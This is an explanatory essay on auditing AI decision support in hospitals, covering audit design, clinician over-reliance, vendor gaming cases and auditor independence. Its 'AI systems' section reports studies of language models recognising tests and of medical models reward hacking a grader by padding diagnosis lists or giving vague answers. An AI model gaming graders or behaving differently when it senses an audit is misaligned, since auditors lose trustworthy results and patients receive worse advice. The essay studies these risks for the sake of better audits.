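# Auditing AI decision support in clinical care

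## Clinical AI decision support and what an audit of it examines

Clinical AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to advise a clinician about a particular patient, leaving the decision to the clinician. The advice may concern a diagnosis, a treatment or how urgently the patient needs attention. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used AI of some kind, based on a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. In the survey, 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, 55% to help interpret medical images, and 54% for what the questionnaire called clinical decision support.

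In an audit, someone checks actual cases and records against a stated standard and reports the result. An auditor of AI decision support examines whether the software's advice was sound and whether the clinician really reviewed it. How well the auditor can determine this depends on the audit's design, including who carries it out, which cases they examine, and whether staff know about it in advance. Few researchers have tested audit designs directly on clinical AI, so much of the evidence comes from older fields such as hospital inspection and environmental auditing.

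### Three kinds of software

A deterioration alert runs in the background of the electronic health record. It computes a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries, and notifies staff when the score crosses a threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the largest US vendor of health records, does this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted it widely. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an independent validation later found that the model separated sick from well patients poorly, that its predicted risks did not match observed ones, and that it could burden staff with a great many alerts.

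An imaging tool works on one image at a time. Software that detects hip fractures, for instance, takes an X-ray of the pelvis and reports whether it detects a fracture. The emergency doctor or radiologist sees this result next to the image. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) uses such a system as its worked example.

Language models that comment on consultations are newer than prediction tools. Suppose a clinician sees a feverish child, types up the findings and plans to prescribe an antibiotic. The model processes the note and generates a comment that the breathing rate is missing and that the clinician cannot rule out severe pneumonia without it. This advice is free text, so an auditor has no single number to compare with the outcome, and a comment can be partly right and partly wrong. It is also hard to tell how common such tools are. None of the eight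 generative uses in the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed matches this one, and the broad "clinical decision support" category mixes language models with older prediction tools.

### One case from data to outcome

In an invented case, an 81-year-old woman with Paget's disease, which deforms bone, comes to an emergency department at night after a fall, unable to put weight on her left leg. A technician X-rays her hip, the software reports no fracture, and the doctor on duty sends her home with painkillers and signs the note. Six days later she returns with a displaced fracture.

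The problem may have begun with the data. The software received only an image, not the information that she could not stand. Images also contain features unrelated to disease. Liu and colleagues cite a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays whose results researchers could distort using left and right markers and shoulder position.

The next thing to examine is the output, which the software usually produces by comparing a score with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.50 and this hip scored 0.46, the result is "no fracture". A hospital that had set the cut-off below 0.46 would have had a warning, but also more false alarms on other patients. The way the result is presented can also cause problems. The doctor may see the verdict without the score or any notice that the software performs badly on deformed bone, or the result may arrive after she has already decided.

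The doctor is supposed to check the AI's advice when she makes her decision. If the AI missed a fracture, she may have studied the image and missed it too, or she may have glanced at "no fracture" and moved on. The second is over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice without properly checking it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a human in the loop protects nobody when clinicians cannot reliably detect the errors, have no time to question the output, or face too many recommendations. Too many recommendations also lead staff to make the opposite mistake of dismissing correct alerts.

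Her signature closes the record. If the note includes a standard line that she reviewed the image and the AI result, that line will appear whether or not she opened the image. The software automatically logs what it showed and what users opened, changed and signed, and this log may contradict the note.

The last thing an audit examines is the outcome. The hospital learned of it here because the patient came back. If she had gone elsewhere, her file would show an uneventful discharge. Outcomes are also an unreliable guide to the quality of review, because a patient can do well after careless review and badly after careful review.

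A missed fracture can therefore have at least five causes, which call for different remedies. Liu and colleagues worry that hospital staff with little understanding of AI will blame the algorithm for every error. They want auditors to separate causes a hospital can prevent, such as bad input or misuse, from those built into the software.

### How an audit differs from other checks

Pre-deployment validation measures the software's accuracy on cases with known answers before anyone relies on it. In a stricter version, the silent trial, the software runs on live patients but staff do not see its output. Validation is necessary, but it often stops early. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.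 Good test results can also fail to carry over to hospital use. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, describe a COVID-19 imaging tool whose area under the curve was above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 over 19 weeks in a hospital. Area under the curve is the probability that the software ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5. Validating the software alone also cannot establish how doctors will use its results, particularly when they are tired.

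Monitoring is the continuous tracking of figures, without judging individual cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists the usual ones, including calibration (whether predicted risks match observed frequencies), performance in subgroups, missing data and how often clinicians override the advice. These figures take little work to produce once the hospital has built the pipeline, and they can reveal drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment and practice change. But they can be ambiguous. If the software is wrong in 4% of cases and clinicians override it in 4% of cases, they may have caught every error, or they may have overridden sound advice and let every error through. Someone has to review the cases to find out which happened.

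Incident reporting begins when a person notices that something went wrong and files a report. It finds harms that nobody thought to measure. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report near misses as well, since another site may lack the safeguard that caught the error. Incident reporting misses errors that nobody notices, such as a wrong "no fracture" result that everyone accepts.

An audit starts with cases, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Its core method is case review, in which an auditor examines one patient's record, the AI output and the clinician's action to judge whether they met a standard set beforehand. An auditor can check a standard such as "the clinician opens the image before signing" but mostly can't check one such as "the clinician exercises appropriate oversight". In practice, the results of one method can prompt the use of another. For example, a jump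 in the override rate is a good reason to review fifty files.

### What auditors examine, and who is involved

An audit examines the system's advice, the clinician's use of it and the organisation's records. A verdict on one does not settle the others. In the invented case, for example, the software was wrong, but the doctor may have done everything the hospital asked of her.

| Object | Question for the auditor | Evidence |
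|---|---|---|
| The system's advice | Was it right for this patient, given what anyone could know then? | Input data, output, software version, later diagnosis |
| The clinician's use of it | Did the clinician check the advice and act on it sensibly? | Log, clinical note, orders, interview |
| The organisation's records | Could an outsider reconstruct what happened, and who answers for it? | Approval documents, version history, monitoring reports, incident files |

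Auditors need to know which version of the software was in use when a case was handled. If a developer updates the software in March, an auditor who then re-runs a February case will get the updated version's result. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) therefore recommends that the hospital keep its own record of the version in use, independent of the vendor's, along with a formal authorisation, a named owner, a change log and a monitoring protocol.

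The developer builds the software and can alter it. The hospital buys it, decides where it runs and holds most of the evidence. The clinician receives the advice and signs off on the decision. The auditor may work for the hospital, the developer or neither. The regulator sets conditions for sale or use, which differ by country.

It is often unclear who is responsible for checking. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum", meaning a gap in who does what rather than a total absence of law. US survey data fit the description loosely. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI named more than one body as accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. This could mean that hospitals have layered oversight of the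 kind banks use, a comparison Chang and colleagues draw, or that each committee assumes another is doing the evaluation.

### The medical algorithmic audit

The best-known template for auditing clinical AI is the medical algorithmic audit, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022. They adapted it from a framework that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues devised for companies auditing their own AI, and kept its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

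During scoping, the auditor records the software's purpose and intended benefit. The hip fracture system was meant to detect fractures near the top of the femur so that patients would reach an orthopaedic ward and surgery sooner. During mapping, the auditor sets out the clinical pathway and lists what could go wrong at each point, using failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. The auditor scores each risk, normally for severity, frequency and how likely staff are to detect it in time, and combines the scores into a number used to rank the risks. Liu and colleagues stress that this number does not measure safety. In the hip audit, the auditor scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4 but dropped detection because staff could not easily detect most of the risks in the existing workflow.

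In artifact collection, auditors gather the documents, datasets and earlier evaluations and, where possible, get access to the model. They rarely see the code. Liu and colleagues think this limits auditors little if they can submit new cases and read the outputs, and ask developers to make that possible.

The core of an audit is testing, in which the auditor looks for patterns in the known errors, compares performance across subgroups, and alters inputs to see which changes make the system fail. In the hip audit, the errors often involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditor then labelled every such hip in the dataset and found an error rate of 50%, against 2.5% overall. These hips made up at most 5% of the images, since a larger share would have pushed the overall error rate above 2.5%. Software can therefore have a low overall error rate and still be wrong half the time for a small group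 of patients, which here includes the woman in the invented case.

Testing subgroups can also show that a system gets answers right for bad reasons. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a detector of pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) whose area under the curve was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 on those without one. The software had partly learned to spot patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Liu and colleagues count a correct output from a clearly flawed process as an algorithmic error because it predicts future errors.

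In the reflection stage, developers and hospitals decide how to act on the audit's findings. A developer can retrain the model or move the cut-off. A hospital can't do either, but it can add human review, exclude certain patients or withdraw the software. It can also agree in advance on a performance level below which it will immediately stop using the software.

This is a persuasive way to find weaknesses in software, though Liu and colleagues support it only with worked examples and don't compare it with another method. It examines clinicians less thoroughly. The mapping stage includes user behaviour, but there is no procedure for sampling routine cases to learn whether doctors looked before they signed. Liu and colleagues also recommend that developers and users carry out the audit jointly, but they don't specify who should conduct it. That works if everyone wants to find the errors, but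 less well if someone games the audit by improving its result without improving the care.

### How many hospitals check after deployment

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after implementation, based on the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital information technology. Conteh and colleagues repeat this figure and add that most of these hospitals lacked continuous drift detection, but the main text of Huang and colleagues gives no figure for that claim.

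Chang and colleagues used the same survey and make the number easier to interpret. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI (71% of the total), 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after implementation, and 79% did so for at least some. Another 18% answered "don't know", and only about 3% said they did nothing. These results therefore don't show that four in ten of these hospitals run AI unchecked. The "don't know" group is arguably the more worrying one, since each hospital was supposed to give the questionnaire to whoever knew most about its health IT.

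The figures probably overstate how closely hospitals check their AI. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half did not respond. Huang and colleagues weighted their results for size, location and similar traits, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, and hospitals with no monitoring had little reason to respond. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* says respondents gave the proportion of their predictive models that had been evaluated for accuracy, for bias and through post-implementation monitoring. Even a quarterly accuracy chart would count. The survey did not ask whether anyone had reviewed individual cases, so the share of hospitals that audit clinical AI in the sense used here is unknown. For imaging, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that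 about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

In November 2026, Yesil wrote in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments had found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. The article doesn't give the review's title or authors, so readers cannot check its methods. The finding is also weak evidence for Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" at launch, because researchers who write up a deployment often leave out the hospital's routine committees.

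Better-documented reviews have similar but less dramatic findings. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for empirical studies of clinical AI after development and included 18. Only some of those studies followed a system in live use, and most of that evidence came from radiology departments in high-income countries.

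## Failure and gaming as targets of an audit

A failure is wrong or harmful advice, or wrong use of advice, that nobody intended. Gaming is conduct that improves the audit result without improving the care or the system under audit. Both can leave the same trace in a record. For example, a doctor who signs off a "no fracture" result without opening the X-ray may have been tired and trusted the software, or she may have known that the auditor counts signatures and never checks the viewing log.

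Gaming differs from failure in that it varies with what the auditor can see. A tired doctor skips looking at the X-ray whether or not anyone will read the file, while a doctor who is gaming the audit opens the image only when she expects someone to check the log. An auditor can apply this test by observing behaviour, without having to establish motive, which is rarely possible.

Suppose an auditor finds faults in 4% of the cases that the hospital expected her to see. If she also finds faults in 4% of comparable cases that the hospital thought nobody would check, the faults are failures rather than gaming. If she instead finds faults in 15% of those unexpected cases, the fault rate drops by 11 percentage points under scrutiny, and an auditor who reads only the expected cases misses almost three quarters of the problem.

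The cases have to be comparable. If the files the audited party expected to be checked come from weekday mornings and the others from nights, the gap may only reflect staffing. The same caution applies to the gap between an AI system's test scores and its performance in use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes this gap to unstated assumptions in the tests. The tests rarely include the noisy questions and long exchanges of real use, so the gap can arise without anyone cheating. To demonstrate gaming, an auditor has to hold the cases constant and change only whether the audited party expects scrutiny.

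### Wrong advice, missing advice and drift

Wrong advice is the easiest failure to find, because the record contains an output to compare with the later diagnosis. The "no fracture" result for the woman with Paget's disease is an example.

An auditor cannot find missing advice by reviewing the advice a system gave. If a sepsis alert should have fired and did not, the patient will not be on the list of alerts. The auditor has to start from patients who turned out to have sepsis and check whether an alert fired for each one. Missing advice can also mislead staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people who used older automated systems overlooked problems that the system failed to flag, and also acted on its wrong advice.

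Drift can result from a software update or from a change in the patients alone. Suppose an alert fires for 90% of sick patients and 10% of well ones. If 10% of patients have the disease, then among 1,000 patients it produces 90 true alerts and 90 false ones, so half the alerts are right. If the share of sick patients falls to 2%, the same software produces 18 true alerts and 98 false ones. Only about 16% of alerts are then right, which gives staff good reason to ignore them.

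Drift can look like gaming if an auditor finds good results in March and hears about bad ones in September. The auditor can tell the two apart by comparing audited and unaudited cases from the same date, because drift affects both alike.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance is a failure on the clinician's side. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of it, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnostic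 reasoning without knowing which participants had received the altered recommendations.

The group given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using the AI was optional; about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

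These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the drop in correct first choices on the other three was about 29 points. A stricter comparison would have given the comparison group no advice on those other three cases. Because it received correct advice instead, some of the gap may come from losing good help rather than from following bad help.

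Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used a design that separates following a wrong suggestion from making the same mistake independently. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The software produced diagnostic suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if it was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden, after adjustment. The difference could be due to chance (*P* = .09), the author team includes the software's vendor, and the cases were deliberately difficult.

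When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still arrived at it in nearly four cases out of ten. An auditor who counts every match with wrong advice as over-reliance will therefore accuse many doctors of deferring to software when they made the same mistake independently.

One remedy is to record the doctor's judgment before the advice appears. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians, who answered dermatology questions, saw an AI answer with cited sources, and could then change their own answers. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the software wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the software's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers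 did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible. Even so, an auditor of software that cites sources should check whether the sources support the advice.

How often clinicians follow wrong advice varies widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings from a simulated AI, whose first ten suggestions were all correct in order to win the readers' trust. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a sample made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations,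 and contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI. A hospital therefore has to measure its own rate rather than take one from these studies.

Over-reliance depends partly on how the software presents its advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers randomised 72 physicians trained in AI to two groups. Both saw six ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice based on three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. An auditor who finds over-reliance may therefore need to examine how the software presents advice as closely as how doctors use it.

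### Developers

From 2009, US law gave doctors and hospitals a financial incentive to adopt certified electronic health record software. To get a product certified, vendors had to attest that it met the government's criteria and pass tests by an accredited body. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* (2017) describes allegations that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, obtained its certificate by deception.

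Certified software had to be able to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its program. The test scripts were public, as the law firm McDermott points out in *False Claims Act Settlement with eClinicalWorks Raises Questions*, so the company could know which codes to type. This is a clear example of gaming, because the software worked for every drug on the test, but a request for a seventeenth would have exposed the shortcut.

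The government also alleged that the software did not accurately record user actions in its audit log and, in certain situations, did not reliably record imaging orders or check for drug interactions. Defects like these could be ordinary bugs, which would make them failures rather than gaming. A faulty log is the most troubling of these defects for an auditor of AI decision support, who depends on the log to learn whether a doctor opened an image. Errors in it can make a doctor look more or less careful than they were.

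The company and some of its staff settled for $155 million without admitting liability, and no court ruled on whether they were liable. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, thought the complaint arguably read more like a list of "hyper-technical critiques" of complex software than an account of fraud. That may be fair to parts of the complaint, but it doesn't explain the drug codes well, since typing in 16 codes has no obvious purpose except to pass a test.

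Certification testing had uncovered none of this. The case began when Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had helped medical practices install the product, filed a whistleblower suit. He received about $30 million of the settlement. The practices had signed statements to the government that they were using properly certified software. On McDermott's reading of the complaint, these statements were false and the doctors did not know it. Even when signed honestly, such statements give little assurance if someone else gamed the certification test.

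Practice Fusion sold health-record software that showed doctors decision-support alerts during consultations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020) reports that the company admitted soliciting and taking kickbacks from an opioid company. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. According to Dorsey & Whitney's (2020) summary of the criminal charges, the pain alerts were inconsistent with guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* reports that, according to court documents, the system produced more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019.

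Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. A little over $26 million of this was a criminal fine and forfeiture. The rest settled civil claims, including claims about thirteen other sponsored alerts, which remain allegations.

The pain alert fits neither definition well. People intended it, so it was not a failure, but nobody designed it to impress an auditor, so it was not gaming. An audit can treat it as a failure, though, because doctors received the same bad advice whether or not anyone was checking. Even in an announced audit, an auditor could have found the problem by comparing the alerts with independent guidelines. The guidelines have to be independent because an auditor who accepted the developer's own choice of standard might have passed every alert. The government alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts.

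The same settlement covers an allegation that does meet the definition of gaming. Certified software had to let users export summaries for all their patients. Practice Fusion allegedly told the certifying body that its product could do this when several versions could not, and then disabled access to the feature after certification. A single test before sale cannot detect a change made later.

### Hospitals and clinicians

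A hospital can game an audit by choosing which cases the auditor sees. Suppose it has handled 1,000 cases with AI advice, and clinicians failed to review the advice properly in 300 of them. If the auditor asks for 30 files and lets the hospital pick, the hospital can hand over 30 that all show proper review. Crude selection is easy to spot, but a hospital can also choose the ward with the best-trained staff, propose a quiet month, or define the audit's scope to exclude night shifts or incomplete records. Each of these choices can have an innocent explanation, so an auditor who suspects gaming should examine the excluded cases.

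Selection can affect a result even when it is honest and done for a good reason. Chanda and colleagues compared their system with the underlying language models only on the 2,207 of 4,855 multiple-choice questions (45.5%) for which the system had classified its retrieved evidence as sufficient. They disclose this, and the comparison is fair because the system and the models answered the same questions. But a hospital that quoted the resulting accuracy of up to 93% as the system's accuracy on all questions would be relying on a favourable selection.

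Clinicians can game an audit by signing without review. A signature takes a second and a proper look at an X-ray may take minutes, so an audit that counts only signatures gives a busy department an incentive to skip the review. The practice can become routine on a large scale. Reporters alleged, for example, that doctors at the US insurer Cigna signed off claim denials in batches.

A doctor who signs off a case after only glancing at the AI result may sincerely believe that she has reviewed it, in which case she is over-relying on the software rather than gaming the audit. To distinguish the two, the auditor can tell the department that audits will now check the log to see whether anyone opened the image. If the share of opened images immediately jumps from 60% to 95%, most of the earlier omissions happened because staff expected no one to check. If the share hardly changes, staff probably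 lack the time or the habit, and the threat of closer checking will not fix that.

Other measures can also be gamed. If an auditor treats a high enough override rate as proof of independent judgement, staff have a reason to override advice on trivial matters, which raises the rate without protecting patients.

### AI systems

An older prediction tool, such as a fixed sepsis score, applies the same formula during an audit as in ordinary use, unless its developer has built in an exception, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its drug codes. A language model, however, can pick up cues in the text it processes that distinguish an audit from ordinary use.

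Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models to tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. The newest release did best within each of three companies' model families. The study measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices unprompted and acts on it. None of the benchmarks in the set was dedicated to clinical work.

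The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is less settled. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering models' internal signals about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model so often stated that it was in a test. The evaluator objected that the results had become unreliable, but did not conclude that the model had behaved better because of the test.

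More realistic tests make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that a model showed signs of recognising a test far less often in simulated everyday traffic than in traditional evaluations. On all three measures, the rate for simulated traffic was within 2.6 times the rate for real traffic. An auditor who adds an invented patient to a hospital's system should therefore check whether the record looks like the hospital's other records.

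A model can also learn to satisfy a grader without doing the task. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to diagnose pathology cases by rewarding it when its list of possible diagnoses contained the right one. They report that models exploited this reward by adding rare diseases to every case, because these occasionally earned the reward, and by giving diagnoses so vague that the grading model accepted them as a match for many diseases. Hua and colleagues responded with a penalty for such answers and a stricter grading procedure.

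Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how gaming grows during training. They trained models on medical questions, with another language model grading each answer against a checklist. At intervals, they used three stronger models to check whether the trained model deserved credit for the checklist items it had newly begun to satisfy according to the grader. With a weak grader, the share of these items for which all three rejected the credit rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Commonly, an answer received credit for meeting only half of a two-part requirement. Even with a strong grader, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct.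 A hospital that lets one AI system grade another against a checklist could have the same problem if developers then tune the product to the grades.

Some high scores that look like gaming are better described as failures of the test. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues removed the images from 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. GPT-5 still chose the right option 37.7% of the time, compared with 66.3% with the images and 20% for random guessing. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a small text-only model, trained on questions and answers without images, beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark. Gu and colleagues say their result does not imply misconduct, since many of the questions are online and models may have memorised them during training. The models were also not changing their behaviour because they were being tested.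 They would use the same shortcuts on a real patient, where those shortcuts would work less well.

These studies show that language models can recognise tests and that medical models can learn to exploit a grader during training, but none of them examined a clinical product in use. It is still unknown whether any AI system now advising clinicians behaves differently when a hospital audits it, so an auditor has reason to test for this rather than assume an answer.

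### A hospital that improves for one month

Suppose a hospital knows that its audit covers May. In May, managers add staff and remind everyone to open the images, and doctors do so for 95% of AI results. In the other eleven months, they do so for 60%. This is gaming even though patients in May received better care, because the audit result doesn't reflect care during the rest of the year.

Whether the audit figure is accurate depends on what it is taken to describe. "95% in May" is accurate, but readers will normally take the figure to describe the hospital in general, and over the whole year doctors opened the images for about 63% of results. The May effort raised the annual figure by 3 points and the audit figure by 35. The 3 points are an improvement in care, and the other 32 are gaming because they raise the audit figure without improving the care it is supposed to represent.

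This holds even if nobody at the hospital meant to deceive anyone. People tend to work more carefully when they know someone is watching, as studies of hand washing in hospitals have found, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that over-reliance on automated advice seems to vary with how accountable people are for the outcome. Over-reliance that began as an honest failure can therefore shrink during an audit and return afterwards. The test based on visibility will count that change as gaming. That correctly measures how far the audit result misleads its readers, but it does not justify accusing the staff of dishonesty.

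A hospital might also have used the audit to fix a real problem. The auditor can find out by looking at June and July. If doctors still open 95% of the images, the hospital has improved. If the rate is back at 60%, the auditor should report the rate for the whole year.

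## Independence of the auditor

An auditor who finds that a hospital improved only for the month of its audit has to report it. If the hospital hired her, she has a reason not to, because it could hire someone else next year.

### Two meanings of "independent review"

"Independent review" has two meanings in writing about clinical AI. In one, a clinician checks the basis for a recommendation herself before acting on it. US law uses the phrase this way in defining which decision-support software counts as a medical device. In the other, someone outside the workflow examines cases and reports on them.

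The clinician's check of an AI output is part of the care, and it often leaves little record. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built and runs itself. For four of them, radiologists click to accept the output, send it for rework or reject it. For another four, imaging specialists correct the output before a clinician inspects it. Staff also review the output of the other nine, but the system captures no formal record of these reviews. Recorded clicks can also be misleading. Clicks on a body composition tool once rose far above the usual weekly count because a new user who wanted a different tool's results was clicking on the wrong ones.

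A clinician's check of AI outputs can't replace an audit, because the check is one of the things an audit examines. A hospital can also have one without the other. A radiologist may check every output carefully even though nobody audits her work, and an outside auditor may find that a whole department signs off on outputs without reviewing them.

### Four questions about an auditor

An auditor can be independent of the developer and still depend on the hospital, so it helps to ask four narrower questions.

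- **Who chooses the auditor?** A hospital that chooses can prefer lenient auditors and drop strict ones. Auditors know this without anyone telling them.
- **Who pays?** A low fee buys a thin audit, and a fee that depends on the findings gives the auditor a reason to shade them.
- **Who controls access to the data?** If the audited department extracts the files, it can decide which ones the auditor sees.
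- **Who receives the report?** If it goes only to the manager who bought the software, that manager can shelve it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how choosing and paying auditors affects their independence comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper: the regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

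Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under the new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
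- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than the measurements cost.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same points in the plant. Auditors knew the probability, but the visits were unannounced.
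- From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To assess the old system, the researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of plants still under it. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% were above it when rechecked. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new rules they were 80% less likely to do so, which lowers the share to roughly 5%.

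Plants knew the date of the audit visit and could run their filters that day, which could explain some of the original gap. But plants under the new rules knew the date too, so this can't easily explain why the gap shrank. A change in which firms did the audits doesn't explain it either, because some firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules.

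About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

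The regulator's penalties probably explain the pattern. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for plants just over the limit. Accurate reports made the worst polluters expect a penalty, and the rest had little reason to change.

The researchers tested the four parts as one package, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. With higher pay but no rechecks, for example, an auditor could take the money and keep inventing readings. With rechecks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends, which may mean the pay itself had an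 effect. But that comparison is not randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that in 2012 the regulator approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the assignments, and the plants pay a fixed cost. This suggests that the source of the money matters less than whether the payer can pick the auditor or vary the fee, although the experiment didn't test that version.

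### What carries over to hospitals

Whether a similar reform would work for clinical AI depends on how far hospitals resemble the plants.

The same kind of conflict of interest arises when a hospital commissions a consultant to audit its AI, because the hospital chooses and pays the person who will judge it. Duflo and colleagues believe this problem exists in every market for third-party audits. But auditing in Gujarat was very poor to begin with, since some auditors apparently never took the measurements. A clinician who audits a hospital probably reads the files and has a professional reputation to protect, so I can't promise an 80% drop in false reports there.

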